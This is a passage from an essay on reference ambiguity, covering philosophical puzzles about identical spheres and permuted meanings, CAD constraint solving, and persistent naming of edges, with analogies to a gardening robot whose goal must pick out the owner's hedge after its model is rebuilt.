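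Philosophers have discussed the same situation without formalism. *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952) is a dialogue about the principle that two different things can't have all their properties in common. One speaker, A, defends the principle. The other, B, asks A to imagine a universe that contains only two identical iron spheres, each a mile in diameter. When A says "Consider one of the spheres, a", B replies, "Which one do you want me to consider?"

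A thinks this is silly, because someone told to "take any book off the shelf" doesn't ask which book. B answers that people know how to take a book off a shelf, whereas nothing in the two-sphere universe would count as picking out a sphere. A visitor could see one sphere on the left and name it, but the universe would then contain a visitor, and the spheres would have new relations to them. B thinks a name such as "the sphere that a visitor would mark first" is only a pretence, since nobody has marked either one.

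A then proposes that each sphere is at some distance from the other and at no distance from itself. B replies that this is equally true of both. Caulton and Butterfield treat such a relation as a real but weak way of telling things apart, which they call weak discernibility. The relation shows that there are two spheres, because nothing is at a distance from itself unless space curves back round, but it doesn't give a description that fits only one of them.

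So picking out one sphere takes more information than counting them. A goal such as "keep both spheres intact" or "keep at least one intact" is clear in Black's universe, but "keep that one intact" is not. Some defenders of A's principle reply that the universe contains only one sphere, in two places. Calosi and Varzi (2014) continue the dialogue in *Back to Black*, with the objection that A can't distinguish this from a universe with one sphere in one place. The equivalent in a CAD program would be to treat the two mouths as one edge, but then the program could no longer represent a tunnel open at both ends.

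In the dialogue, B also proposes a larger universe in which everything on one side of a plane, including Napoleon, has a mirror-image copy on the other. A objects that one Napoleon would have his heart on the left and the other on the right, and B concedes. As with the cube, a reflection stops being a symmetry once orientation counts as a fact. B could have avoided the objection with a universe in which a half-turn around an axis carries everything to its copy, because a rotation preserves handedness.

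B's visitor is the most useful part of the story for an agent, because an agent has a position in the world it describes. It can refer to "the one on my left" when nothing else separates two objects, much as a CAD user can click on one mouth of the tunnel. Both ways of pointing work when they are used, but "the one on my left" may fit the other object as soon as the agent turns around.

### Putnam's permutations and Lewis's reply

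Black's problem requires a symmetrical world. In *Realism and Reason*, and again in *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam raised a more radical doubt that needs no symmetry. One version, usually called the permutation argument, works by reinterpreting all the words at once.

The gardening robot's list describes a green hedge and a blue pond. Suppose "the hedge" referred to the pond and "the pond" to the hedge, and every other word were reinterpreted to match, so that "green" applied to the pond and "blue" to the hedge. "The hedge is green" would still be true, because "the hedge" would refer to the pond and "green" would apply to it. The same holds for every other sentence, by the same step-by-step argument as for symmetries. The only difference is that the meanings of the words change along with the objects, so the hedge and the pond don't have to resemble each other. So a complete list of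 true sentences doesn't determine what any word in it refers to.

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) restates the wider conclusion that if the only constraint on what our words refer to is that our whole theory come out true, then almost any world can make almost any theory true under some interpretation, unless the world has too few things in it or the theory contradicts itself. An obvious response is to add a requirement, for example that "hedge" must refer to whatever causes people to say "hedge". Putnam replies that this is just more theory, because the word "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other.

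Lewis finds the conclusion incredible and argues that this answer confuses the causal constraint with the sentence that states it. The interpretation must actually conform to the constraint, and it isn't enough for the sentence to come out true under some reading. Lewis prefers a different constraint, on the referents. Some things and classes have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are more eligible to be what a word means. Eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is an object made up of the coffee in a cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and a shoe. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances eligible referents against making the theory true.

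This settles the case of the swapped garden, because the new reading requires "green" to cover the lawn and the pond but not the hedge, which is a much less natural class than the green things. But eligibility can't help with the tunnel or the spheres, because the two mouths are equally natural, and so are the two spheres. It may not settle what counts as the hedge either. Lewis accepts that some words refer equally to two good candidates, and cites Newton's word "mass", for which later physics offers both rest mass and relativistic mass. A row of bushes and its foliage could be another such pair.

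The permutation argument matters less for a robot that is already running. Its camera and shears connect item 4 to the hedge, even if no sentence in the model describes that connection, and calling the hedge "the pond" wouldn't change what the robot cuts. The argument matters more when the robot rebuilds its model. If a correspondence between old and new items only has to keep the old statements true under some reading, a great many correspondences will pass, and several translations of the goal may fit equally well.

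A goal that identifies its object by description, however detailed, can thus fail to distinguish between two objects that a symmetry of the model exchanges. If the owner cares which one the robot acts on, the goal needs a fact from outside the description, such as a mark, a record of where the object came from or an answer from the owner. That fact must also survive the rebuild, or the robot will have to guess again.

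## A sketch with too few constraints, and how the program shows it

The tunnel's two mouths were parts of one finished shape, but a designer's instructions can also leave open which shape to build. To make the flat outline for a modelling step, the designer draws a rough sketch and then adds geometric constraints, which are statements such as "this side is 40 mm long", "these lines meet at 60 degrees" or "this arc touches that line". The program's geometric constraint solver looks for positions that satisfy all of them. A sketch is underspecified if its constraints have more than one solution.

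### Counting what the constraints leave free

The positions of n points in a plane take 2n coordinates. Three of these only determine where the whole figure lies and which way it faces, because one can slide it in two directions and turn it. Each independent constraint removes one more freedom, so a figure with m independent constraints has

2n − 3 − m

degrees of freedom left in its shape. For a triangle with three given sides this is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0.

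It is hard to know which constraints are independent. The *Reference Manual* for SolveSpace, a free CAD program, gives the example of a triangle with angles of 30, 50 and 100 degrees. Any two of these angles determine the third, so m is 2, not 3, and the triangle can still be any size.

A sketch can also have the right total number of constraints but too many in one part and too few in another. Five points need 2 × 5 − 3 = 7 distances. Suppose the designer uses six of them on the sides and diagonals of a quadrilateral, and the seventh to attach the fifth point to one corner. Four points need only five distances, so the sixth either repeats what the others imply or contradicts them, while the fifth point can still swing around its corner. A theorem usually credited to Gerard Laman implies that distances between points are independent, so none repeats or contradicts the others, if no group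 of k points (two or more) has more than 2k − 3 distances among its members, as long as the points aren't in a special position.

Special positions occur in practice because designers like equal lengths and parallel lines. If three bars join the corners of one triangle to the corners of another, the figure has six points and nine distances. The count gives zero, and the figure is normally rigid. But if the triangles are identical and face the same way, and the bars are equal, one triangle can swing alongside the other like one half of a parallel ruler. Hoffmann's 2005 review, *Constraint-Based Computer-Aided Design*, therefore distinguishes a "structurally" well-constrained sketch, which passes an analysis of this kind, from one that really has a finite number of solutions.

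### A kite or an arrowhead

In a quadrilateral ABCD, AB and BC are 13 cm long, and CD and DA are 15 cm. The count is 8 − 3 − 4 = 1, so one degree of freedom remains. Four strips of card pinned together at the corners would flex, and the distance from A to C could be anything from 0 to 26 cm.

Now the designer fixes the diagonal AC at 24 cm. The count drops to zero, and the figure no longer flexes. Suppose A and C lie on a horizontal line. B is 13 cm from both, so it lies √(13² − 12²) = 5 cm directly above or below the midpoint of AC. D is 15 cm from both, so it lies √(15² − 12²) = 9 cm above or below the same midpoint. The quadrilateral is a kite with B and D 14 cm apart if they are on opposite sides of AC, or an arrowhead with B and D 4 cm apart if they are on the same side.

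Each of these has a mirror image, which makes four solutions. No rotation or reflection turns the kite into the arrowhead, so they aren't related by a symmetry as the tunnel's mouths are. The designer would see the difference at once, but all five stated lengths are the same in both.

The number of solutions can grow quickly as points are added. In *A Geometric Constraint Solver*, Bouma, Fudos and colleagues (1993) consider points that the solver can place one after another, each at given distances from two points it has already placed. Each new point lies where two circles meet, so it usually has two possible positions. A sketch with n points can therefore have up to 2ⁿ⁻² solutions, or 262,144 for twenty points.

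### The root identification problem

Bouma and colleagues called finding the intended solution the "root identification problem", because it means choosing among the roots of a system of equations. In the example, the height h of B satisfies h² = 25, which has roots 5 and −5. They complained that most of the literature tacitly assumed this choice was easy.

Stating more facts can remove the ambiguity, but it can also make the sketch hard to solve. If a line is 5 cm from one parallel line and 3 cm from another, those two are either 8 cm or 2 cm apart, and the designer can state which. With a long chain of parallel lines, the solver has to choose a direction for every step so that the steps add up to the required total. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Capoyleas, who also worked on naming the slot's edges,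 proved that finding a solution whose outline doesn't cross itself is NP-complete too.

Bouma and colleagues' solver instead bases its choices on the designer's rough sketch. If a point lies to the left of the line from one point to another in the sketch, the solver keeps it on the left where possible. So if the designer draws B and D on opposite sides of AC, the result is a kite. The solver has only a few such rules, and in the team's experiments they mostly gave the result a user would expect.

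The rules are less reliable after an edit. In one of the paper's examples, an arc rounds the corner between two lines. When the designer reduces the sketch's angles to 30 degrees, the solver keeps the arc's centre on the same side of each line, but the centre must now be on the other side for the arc to round the corner. The old drawing, though accurate for the old angles, is poor evidence of what the designer wants at the new ones.

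The solver has a browsing mode for these cases. The solutions form a tree, with a branch wherever an element could go in more than one place. The user steps back through the construction, sees the element placed at each stage highlighted along with the number of possible positions, and picks another. Moving from one solution to the next takes a number of steps proportional to the depth of the tree, so the user doesn't have to look through 262,144 drawings. Bouma and colleagues reported that most users learned this very quickly. Hoffmann, one of those colleagues, was less optimistic twelve years later. According to the 2005 review, such dialogues require the user to understand how the solver works, "and most users do not".

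The 1993 paper also proposes drawing in stages to avoid some of the ambiguity. The designer would first draw the outline with a sharp corner, then round the corner in a separate step. The program would then have a record that the arc is there to round that corner, much like Lequette's rule for selecting the edges around a rib.

### What the program reports and what it settles silently

Designers need to know whether a sketch has infinitely many solutions, a finite number, or none. Hoffmann calls these cases underconstrained, well-constrained, and inconsistently overconstrained. The quadrilateral with a diagonal is well-constrained by this definition, even though it could be a kite or an arrowhead. Two current programs divide sketches the same way in their displays.

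| Solutions | SolveSpace | FreeCAD |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous range | On request, a large cyan square on every point that can still move; the user can drag these points | The number of degrees of freedom; clicking it selects the elements that are still free |
| Several separate ones | No warning; the solver picks one | No warning; the solver picks one |
| None, because constraints conflict | A red background, an error and a list of constraints that the user could remove | A message with the numbers of the conflicting constraints; clicking it selects them |

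Dragging is probably the clearest of these displays, because the user sees the movement that the missing constraint would have to prevent. SolveSpace illustrates it with a four-bar linkage, the quadrilateral without its diagonal. As the user drags the linkage through its full range, the program draws the path of one point.

FreeCAD's *Sketcher Dialog* lists eight possible messages about a sketch, and none covers a sketch with several separate solutions. If the designer also anchors the quadrilateral to the page, the message will be "Fully constrained" for both the kite and the arrowhead. The dialog can also hide a freedom, because it shows only the first message that applies, and messages about conflicts and redundancies come before those about missing constraints. In the five-point example, the user would see a message about the surplus diagonal and would learn about the swinging point only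 after removing that diagonal. SolveSpace's tutorial warns that an overconstrained sketch can still have freedoms.

A solver can also fail on a hard problem that has a solution. In *Tree-decomposable and Underconstrained Geometric Constraint Problems*, Fudos, Hoffmann and Joan-Arinyo (2016) expect a solver without a solution to report that it found none, which is a weaker claim than that none exists. For an impossible triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 10, SolveSpace shows an error without listing constraints to remove, and according to its manual, the same kind of error may come from a defect in the solver.

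When a sketch has several separate solutions, the one the solver finds depends on the drawing. According to SolveSpace's *Solving Constraints*, the solver uses a modified version of Newton's method, which starts from the drawn positions and repeatedly corrects them until the constraints hold. It generally ends at a solution near those positions. The page calls this "generally a reasonable choice", but a large change to a dimension can lead the solver to a different solution. The manual recommends making such a change in steps. To go from 10 to 30 degrees in ten steps, for example, the program solves the sketch at 12 degrees, then at 14, and so on, each time starting from the previous result.

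Small steps don't help if two solutions coincide along the way. Suppose the designer lengthens AC to 26 cm and then shortens it again. At 26 cm, B lies on the line AC, and the kite and the arrowhead are the same figure. As AC shortens, B could move to either side of the line.

A program can show the user some of these choices. Two crossing lines form two angles, and when the user constrains the angle between them, SolveSpace picks one arbitrarily. It draws an arc to show which, and a menu command switches to the other. SolveSpace shows less when the user constrains a point's distance from a line. It stores the distance with a plus or minus sign for the side, but the sketch always shows it as positive. The user can flip the point to the other side by entering a negative number.

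### Choosing which options to show

Commercial programs already offer alternative repairs when constraints conflict. An assistant in SolidWorks lets the user cycle through possible repairs of an overconstrained sketch. It strikes through whatever a repair would delete. If a repair would move existing geometry, the assistant shows that geometry for comparison.

Fusion's AutoConstrain tool suggests several sets of missing constraints for a sketch and selects the first by default, according to Autodesk's *Automatically constrain and dimension your sketch*. Autodesk Research's *Using AI to Power AutoConstrain in Fusion Automated Sketching* says the company trained the tool's model by removing constraints from existing sketches and having it predict them. The suggestions therefore reflect what other designers usually wanted, which may be of little help with an unusual part.

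*A decision-support method for information inconsistency resolution in direct modeling* (Zou and Feng, 2019) describes a way to generate and rank such options for solids. In direct modelling, the user pushes or pulls a face without editing the modelling steps, and the stored constraints may no longer suit the new shape. The method first updates the constraints' values to match the shape and deletes any constraints that no longer apply. It then calculates how each remaining constraint would respond to tiny movements of the geometry. The model has too many constraints if one constraint's response always follows from the responses of others, and too few if some faces can move relative to each other without affecting any constraint.

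Next, the method isolates each problem. In a block with eight constraints, an edit leaves face 2 parallel to face 4, and both perpendicular to face 5. Any two of these constraints imply the third, so removing one of the three solves the problem. The program doesn't offer to remove any of the other five, because that would leave the redundancy in place. For missing constraints, the method finds the largest rigid pieces of the model and offers only constraints that connect two of them without creating a new conflict.

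The program ranks the remaining options by type, because earlier studies found that some kinds of constraint, such as parallel faces, carry more engineering knowledge than others. It breaks ties in favor of the option that would make the shape change least if someone later altered a dimension slightly. The user accepts or rejects the suggestions, and the program then checks the model again.

Zou and Feng tried this on a crank and an engine bracket. For each part, they applied the top suggestions and lower-ranked ones, then changed a dimension and compared the resulting shapes. Three experienced mechanical engineers all preferred the shapes produced by the top suggestions, but two said they had seen the rejected version of the crank in practice. Three of the options for the crank also had the same score, although they corresponded to clearly different intentions. Zou and Feng concluded that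 letting the user decide should be the primary mode and automatic repair the secondary one.

This is modest evidence for the ranking, because the test used two parts and three judges, and the researchers chose the alternatives themselves. The stronger result is the filter, which removes options that can't work before anyone has to consider them. The prototype also listed its options as plain text, so users had to imagine how each would behave. Zou and Feng suggested animations instead. *Variational Direct Modeling* (Zou, Feng and Gao, 2023) presents a later framework that extends the approach to edits that leave faces without a valid boundary. In those edits, the choices for neighbouring faces depend on each other because two faces have to share each edge.

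A test based on tiny movements can't reveal separate solutions. The kite and the arrowhead are both rigid, so both would pass the test, and tiny movements would never lead from one to the other.

A gardening robot that reports an underspecified goal would likewise have to search for readings of "the hedge" that are very different from its current one, and tell the owner if the search was incomplete. The report would have to describe each reading by a result the owner can picture, such as a wall with or without its ivy, and state which reading the robot will follow if nobody answers. If the owner's instructions conflict, the report should list the smallest group that can't all be satisfied, and anything that would still be undetermined if the owner dropped one of them.

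## Referring only to what persists, and stopping to ask the designer

The naming and matching schemes described so far all try to find an old face or edge again in a newly computed shape. Bidarra, Nyirenda and Bronsvoort (2005), in *A Feature-Based Solution to the Persistent Naming Problem*, called this "a wrong starting point". They argued that faces and edges of the computed shape don't persist, so no general method can keep track of them. In their view, a design should refer only to the modelling steps that define it and their parameters. If such a reference stops identifying a single edge, the program should ask the designer.

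In *Persistent Naming Through Persistent Entities* (2002), Bidarra and Bronsvoort had already questioned whether modelling steps need to refer to the computed shape at all. When a step refers to an edge of that shape, the model's definition depends on the shape, even though the program computes the shape from the definition. They considered this circular dependence the main cause of the problem.

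One of their examples is a part with a round slot in its top and a rib positioned by its distance from one of the slot's edges. The designer moves the slot sideways until the strip of top face beside it disappears, and the edge merges with another. Some commercial programs then measured the rib's distance from a different edge of the slot. Others flipped the rib to the far side of the slot, where it no longer touched the part.

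### Faces that belong to the definition

A feature is a shape that a modelling step adds or removes, such as a block, a slot or a hole. Each type of feature has a fixed set of named faces, called feature faces. A round hole, for example, has a top, a bottom and a side. Adding the feature's name gives names such as "block.top" and "slot.side". Each of these names refers to exactly one thing in the definition for as long as the designer keeps the feature.

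When a slot cuts across the top of a block, the visible top face splits into two pieces. The feature face block.top is still one face, because it belongs to the block as the designer specified it. Later steps can split or remove its visible surface, but not the feature face itself.

The program still has to match each visible face to a feature face, so every visible face carries the name of the feature face it comes from. If a later step splits a visible face, all the pieces keep the name. The program merges two neighbouring faces in the same plane only if both come from the same feature face. It can then store the right feature face whatever the designer clicks on. This would have helped with Lequette's merged face, since the two original faces would have stayed separate and the file would show which one the designer clicked, though not whether the designer had a reason for clicking it.

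Steps can also refer to the invisible elements of features, such as the axis of a hole, and to free-standing planes that the designer adds. A designer might position a hole by its distance from block.right and slot.left. The program then prevents the designer from deleting the slot until they have repositioned the hole, perhaps by its distance from the front of the block.

### Naming an edge by two faces and a discriminator

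Roundings and bevels are harder because they need an edge, and many edges exist only because two features intersect. Bidarra and colleagues name an edge by the two feature faces that meet there, plus a discriminator that separates it from any other edges between the same two faces.

Suppose a slot cuts through the edge between the top and right faces of a block and leaves a piece of that edge on either side. The name of the front piece is

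(⟨block.top, block.right⟩, ⟨block.front, slot.left⟩),

where the second pair lists the faces at its two ends. This is always enough for flat faces. Two flat faces meet along one straight line, and any other flat face crosses that line at most once, so the faces at the ends determine both end points.

It isn't enough for the round slot whose rounding jumped in Pro/ENGINEER. Both edges of that slot lie between block.top and slot.side, and both run from the front of the block to the back. In such cases the program automatically places a plane through the slot's axis, perpendicular to the top of the block. The space on either side of the plane is a half-space, and the program calls one positive and the other negative. If the positive side is on the left, the left edge becomes

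(⟨block.top, slot.side⟩, ⟨block.front, block.back, plane.positive⟩).

The plane moves with the slot. If the edges are 40 mm and 60 mm from the left end of the block, the plane is at 50 mm. When the designer moves the slot 20 mm to the left, the edges are at 20 mm and 40 mm and the plane is at 30 mm. The left edge is still to the left of the plane, so the rounding stays on it, unlike a rounding tied to a stored point. The name also still works after the designer bevels the block's outer edge, a change that made the description by neighbours fail.

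### Three ways to lose an edge

Bidarra and colleagues list three conditions under which the program can't find an edge from its name:

1. The two feature faces no longer meet, for example because the designer has moved the slot clear of the block.
2. The faces meet, but no edge fits the discriminator. If the slot moves to the left end of the block, its left edge disappears. The right edge is still there, but it is on the wrong side of the plane.
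3. The faces meet, and several edges fit.

In the second case, many commercial programs rounded the remaining edge anyway. The 2002 version of the method would probably have done the same, because it ignored the plane whenever the two faces met in only one edge. The 2005 version checks the discriminator in that case too.

The third condition can arise when there was only one candidate edge at the time the program named it. Bidarra and Bronsvoort describe a slot that at first meets a cylinder in a single edge, so the name needs no discriminator. After the slot moves, it meets the cylinder in two edges, and the user has to choose one or both.

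It can also arise when the name did have a discriminator, as with two crossing holes. Suppose a vertical hole of radius 6 mm crosses a horizontal hole of radius 10 mm, and their axes intersect. The vertical hole enters the horizontal one through its ceiling and leaves through its floor, so their side faces meet in two edges, each a closed curve. A level plane through the horizontal hole's axis separates them, and the designer rounds the upper edge.

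Measure x along the horizontal hole, y across it and z upwards, all from the point where the axes cross, and let r be the radius of the vertical hole. Every point on the two edges satisfies

y² + z² = 10² and x² + y² = r².

With r = 6, y is never more than 6, so z² is at least 100 − 36 = 64. The upper edge therefore stays between 8 and 10 mm above the plane, and the lower edge is its mirror image. As the designer widens the vertical hole, the two edges bend towards each other, and at r = 9.9 the upper edge comes within about 1.4 mm of the plane.

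At r = 10, subtracting the two equations gives x² = z², so z is either x or −x. The holes now meet in two sloping ellipses that cross each other at two points, both on the level plane. These points cut each ellipse in half, making four edges. Two lie below the plane and two above it, and the stored name fits both of the upper ones.

The old upper edge has become the two upper edges, so a designer who wanted it rounded probably wants both rounded. But if the designer increases r to 12, x² is at least 144 − 100 = 44, so there are two edges again, one to the left of the vertical axis and one to the right. Each runs both above and below the plane, so neither fits the stored name, which is the second condition. Each also continues half of the old upper edge and half of the old lower one, so there is no reason to pick one over the other as the edge that the designer rounded.

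### Suspending the rebuild

When one of these conditions occurs, Bidarra and colleagues want the program to suspend the rebuild at that step and explain the violation. The designer can then

- delete the rounding,
- redirect it to another edge that exists in the new shape,
- cancel the edit that caused the problem, or
- if several edges fit, add roundings to the others as well.

The rebuild continues only after the designer has chosen. Their reason is that there are usually several "equally admissible solutions", so a program that always chooses for itself will sometimes choose badly. They contrast this with a commercial program that silently rounded one of the four edges in the case of the equal-radius holes.

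The explanation has to be specific to be useful. Cheng, Olechowski and Zhou (2025), in *It's a Complete Haystack*, studied 100 forum threads and interviewed ten engineers about links between CAD models. One user complained that Onshape's message "Some dependencies are missing" was like a compiler reporting that a program has errors without listing them. Users can't repair a link if they don't know what it used to refer to. A half-space name contains much of what a specific message needs. For the holes, the program could report that hole1.side and hole2.side now meet in two edges above the plane instead of one.

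A program could also warn the designer before the edit. *Tracking topological changes in feature models* (Van der Meiden and Bronsvoort, 2007) presents a method for calculating the parameter values at which a shape's topology changes. For the radius of the vertical hole, 10 mm is such a value.

### The burden of interruptions

Creo, the successor to Pro/ENGINEER, has had a similar procedure for all rebuild failures, not only lost references. In resolve mode, the program doesn't rebuild the failed step or any later one, and the user can't save the file, according to PTC's *About Resolve Mode*. To continue, the user has to redefine, suppress (switch off) or delete the failed step.

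PTC's *About No Resolve Mode* describes the alternative, which is to mark the step as failed and finish the rebuild without it. The user can save the model, work on other parts of it and fix the failure later. This mode is the default. PTC has deprecated the setting that selects between the two modes since Creo 7.0, and its *How to handle error with deprecated config.pro option regen_failure_handling* (2020) advises against using it.

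In *Resolve Mode or No Resolve Mode* (JWayman, 2014), a thread on PTC's forum, users disagreed about the change. One team hadn't known about resolve mode and had stored models with unnoticed errors for about a year. When it turned the mode on, those models became "awful to open" because the program stopped at every error. Another user was glad to be rid of the interruptions, especially in large assemblies, where some failures disappear by themselves a few steps later. A third guessed that 80 to 95% of failures come from flaws in the software, not from bad modelling. If that is even roughly right, most of the interruptions didn't require a decision from the designer.

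These are anecdotes, but they suggest separating two parts of the 2005 proposal. If the program marks a step as failed, it still doesn't pick an edge that the designer never chose, which is the more important part. The designer just doesn't have to answer immediately. The risk is that nobody ever answers, as happened to the team with a year of unnoticed errors.

### What the method can't name

Bidarra and colleagues validated half-space names on flat, cylindrical, spherical and ring-shaped faces. Free-form shapes are harder because they can cross any number of times, and a fixed set of planes may not separate all the crossings. Cascaval and colleagues had the same difficulty with splines (smooth free-form curves) in a newer method based on each element's history. They note that fewer than 5% of the models in one public collection contain splines, but that their system can't safely model a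 highly curved object such as a helmet.

Cascaval and colleagues also criticise the 2005 method for naming only persistent elements and for needing a person to resolve ambiguous cases. The first criticism seems slightly too strong, since a half-space name does pick out an edge of the computed shape. But it picks out only one edge, and the rounding around Lequette's rib needs a rule that selects however many edges the rib has. The second criticism matters most when no designer is present. A program that tries thousands of hole sizes to find the lightest part can't stop for an answer at each one. Cascaval and colleagues instead have the designer write a selection rule beforehand that covers the different shapes.

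*A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design* (2025) applies a stricter version of the principle to a language in which AI models write two-dimensional CAD designs. Jones, Hähnlein and colleagues found that language models struggle with long chains of selection rules, so their language allows references only to geometry that exists before any shapes are joined or subtracted. A program can refer to a rectangle and to a circle cut out of it, but not to the corners where the circle crosses the rectangle's top side.

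Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point out that the language can still produce the same shapes, because the program can calculate any position it needs. In the slot example, if the circle has radius r and its centre is at horizontal position c, a distance d below the top side, the corners are at c ± √(r² − d²). Whoever writes the program has to work out this formula and notice that there are no corners when d is greater than r.

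### Whether a goal has anything similar

Bidarra and colleagues require a clear separation between the definition and the resulting shape. In CAD, the definition comes first, so a hole exists because the designer specified it, and the program can label each piece of its surface while making it. A gardening robot, by contrast, starts with a hedge that was already there. It works out its world model from pictures, which don't include the owner's label.

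An agent's possible sensor readings stay the same through every rebuild, but de Blanc's objection to defining goals over them still applies. In CAD, by contrast, the things that persist are also things the designer wants to control. The closest equivalent for a robot would be a hedge it had planted from the owner's plan, with a record of where each bush went. "Row 3 of the plan" would then work much like a feature face, provided the robot kept the record and could match the recorded positions to places in its new model.

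When a goal is about something the agent didn't make, only the last part of the method applies. If nothing in the new model fits the owner's description of the hedge, or several things do, the robot can leave the shears off and report which part of the description failed.

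## Writing the selection rule in advance for every shape

In the language that Cascaval and colleagues designed, a reference is a query, such as "the edges of the finished shape that come from this square's bottom side". The program stores the query instead of a particular edge, and after every rebuild it selects whatever matches the query in the new shape. The designer decides beforehand what the reference should mean in each kind of shape, so the program doesn't have to guess or prompt the designer.

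### Three designs that broke in Onshape

Cascaval and colleagues started from three small designs that failed in Onshape when one parameter changed. One shows the spurious reference described earlier, in which Onshape trimmed new corners after the old ones had disappeared inside the solid.

A reference can also be lost. Two rectangles cut a piece out of a larger one, and the designer selects a corner that the cut leaves on the larger rectangle's left side. When one of the cutting rectangles moves, the left side still has such a corner, but Onshape finds no match for the one the designer selected.

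Both failures occur together in a design where two rectangles and two circles overlap. The designer makes a solid from some of the regions their outlines form. Lengthening one rectangle changes how the outlines cross. Onshape then includes a region the designer didn't want, leaves out one that belongs, and builds a garbled solid.

Other programs fail on the same kind of edit in different ways. In *Interactive Programming for Parametric CAD*, Mathur, Pirron and Zufferey (2020) rounded the edge where a hollow rod meets a rectangular base and then made the base narrower. FreeCAD rounded one edge on the right, Fusion rounded two opposite sides, and Onshape changed the shape of the rod. The researchers also lengthened the top edges of a professionally designed bracket, from a project to replicate Apollo 11's hatch, and Fusion left one edge unrounded.

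### What a reference language has to allow

Cascaval and colleagues set three requirements for a language that avoids such failures.

- **Selectability:** the designer can write a query for any element of any shape the program can produce. Suppose a slot grows until it runs into another slot and splits an edge in two. The designer must be able to choose the whole edge before the split and either half, both or neither afterwards. Ordinary CAD programs only let the user choose in the shape currently on the screen.
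- **Smoothness:** the designer can write queries that don't jump while the shape changes continuously. "The edge nearest to this point" fails this test. As a polygon turns around its centre, a different edge becomes the nearest, and the reference jumps although the polygon has moved smoothly.
- **Distinguishability:** for any two shapes with different topology, some query finds something in one and nothing in the other. The designer can use such a query to forbid a whole class of shapes. In the paper's example, the designer rules out any shape in which a hole and a bevel affect the same face, because it would be a problem in manufacturing.

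### Lineage links

Lineage is the record of which earlier elements each new element was made from. As the program runs, every operation adds links from its input elements to its output elements. There are three kinds of links.

- A subset link means that the output is a part or an unchanged copy of the input, such as a side that a cut has shortened. A point where two sides cross counts as a subset of both.
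- A transform link connects an element to its counterpart after the program moves, turns, scales or mirrors a shape.
- A deriving link means that the operation made something new out of the input. For example, it connects a corner to the edge that replaces it after a bevel.

The query from(x) selects everything that the program can reach from x, or from a part of x, along subset and transform links. The query derivedFrom(x) also follows deriving links. Designers can combine queries with "and", "or" and "not", or select an element by what it contains.

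Both queries follow links through any number of operations, so they don't get longer as the design grows. Cascaval and colleagues rejected using an element's complete history as its name because such names are long and would change if one operation were added in the middle of the design.

### Joining two squares

Suppose square A has 4 cm sides and its lower left corner at (0, 0). The program joins it to square B, and the designer wants a groove along whatever remains of B's bottom side. The result depends on B's size and position.

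| B's side | B's lower left corner | B's bottom side | from(B.bottom) | derivedFrom(B.bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | (2, 2) | Left half inside A | One edge, 2 cm long | The same edge |
| 8 cm | (−2, 2) | Middle inside A | Two edges, each 2 cm long | The same two edges |
| 2 cm | (1, 3) | Entirely inside A | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 cm | (2, 0) | In line with A's bottom side | Nothing | One edge, 6 cm long |

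In the last row, the program merges the two bottom sides into one edge. This edge is longer than B's bottom side, so it can't be a subset of that side, and only a deriving link connects the two. The designer can therefore decide whether the groove runs along a merged edge by choosing between the two queries.

The CAD program Onshape makes this choice for the user. *Program Synthesis in Spreadsheets and CAD* (2026), a post from PLSE, a programming languages group at the University of Washington, shows a bevelled edge that merges with another after an edit. Onshape bevels the whole merged edge, although some users would want it left alone.

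The 8 cm square gets two grooves, which would surprise a designer who expected one. The designer can prevent this with an assertion. Putting "single" around the query stops the program with an error unless the query finds exactly one element, and "empty" stops it if the query finds anything. When a program is searching through many designs automatically, the error marks that combination of dimensions as invalid, and the search can continue.

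### A corner whose parents change

Finding the lost corner in Onshape requires a query that still works when the topology changes. Suppose the two cutting rectangles, L1 and L2, both cut through the left side of the large rectangle, R, and extend past its top. The bottom of L1 is 6 cm above R's base, and the bottom of L2 is h cm above it. The corner is where the lower of the two bottoms crosses R's left side, at a height of min(6, h) cm.

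The corner comes from R.left and L1.bottom when h is 7, but from R.left and L2.bottom when h is 5. A query that mentions only L1 would miss the corner when h is 5, so Cascaval and colleagues select the point that comes from R.left and either L1.bottom or L2.bottom. This is safe because min(6, h) changes continuously, so the corner doesn't jump when its parents change.

The selection rule does not cover the case of exactly h = 6, where the program may merge the two bottoms into one longer edge. Under the published rules, only a deriving link leads to that edge, so to cover this case the designer would have to use derivedFrom for the cutting rectangles.

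The designer can also write short queries for the other two failures. For the buried corners, the designer selects points that come from the top of one rectangle but not from either of two others. This query finds the corners while they are exposed and nothing once they are buried. For the garbled solid, the designer selects every region that contains a point from the outer rectangle.

### Why every element has its own query

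Cascaval and colleagues sketch a proof that every element has a query that selects it and never selects more than one element, whatever the dimensions. They go through the design one operation at a time and show that if every input of an operation has such a query, every output has one too.

1. The designer can name each part of a basic shape directly, as in "A.bottom".
2. Moving or turning a shape gives each part exactly one counterpart, so from(the old part) selects it.
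3. Two straight sides that cross do so only once, so "from both sides" selects the crossing. A line and an arc can cross twice. The program puts the crossing nearer the line's start in one set and the other crossing in another, and the designer queries one of the sets. For two arcs, the program draws a line through their centres, which leaves one crossing on each side.
4. Two end points identify an edge. If a straight edge and an arc share both ends, the query also names the shape that the edge comes from.
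5. A bevel's new edge is the one derived from the corner that it replaced.

Smoothness follows because crossings move continuously with the lines and don't switch sets as long as both exist. For distinguishability, suppose one shape has more elements than another. Either the query for one of its elements finds nothing in the smaller shape, or the queries for two of its elements find the same element there. In the second case, "from both" finds something only in the smaller shape. If the shapes have the same number of elements but different connections, a query for an edge that contains a particular point succeeds in only one of them.

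This is consistent with the theorem that descriptions can't separate elements that a symmetry exchanges. The designer's program names each side and gives each line a start and an end, so the sides are no longer interchangeable. Unlike a mark on the finished shape, these names survive a rebuild because they are part of the program.

The sets also help with the slot whose rounding jumped in Pro/ENGINEER. If the designer draws the slot as a circle cutting the top side of a rectangle, the left crossing stays in the same set as the slot moves. But if the slot slides off the left end, only the right crossing remains, and the program puts single crossings in a third set, so a query for the right crossing would find nothing. Adding the third set to the query would fix this, but the query would then pick the left crossing if the slot slid off the right end. The half-space names of Bidarra and colleagues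 handle both cases, because the dividing plane moves with the slot.

### Results and limits

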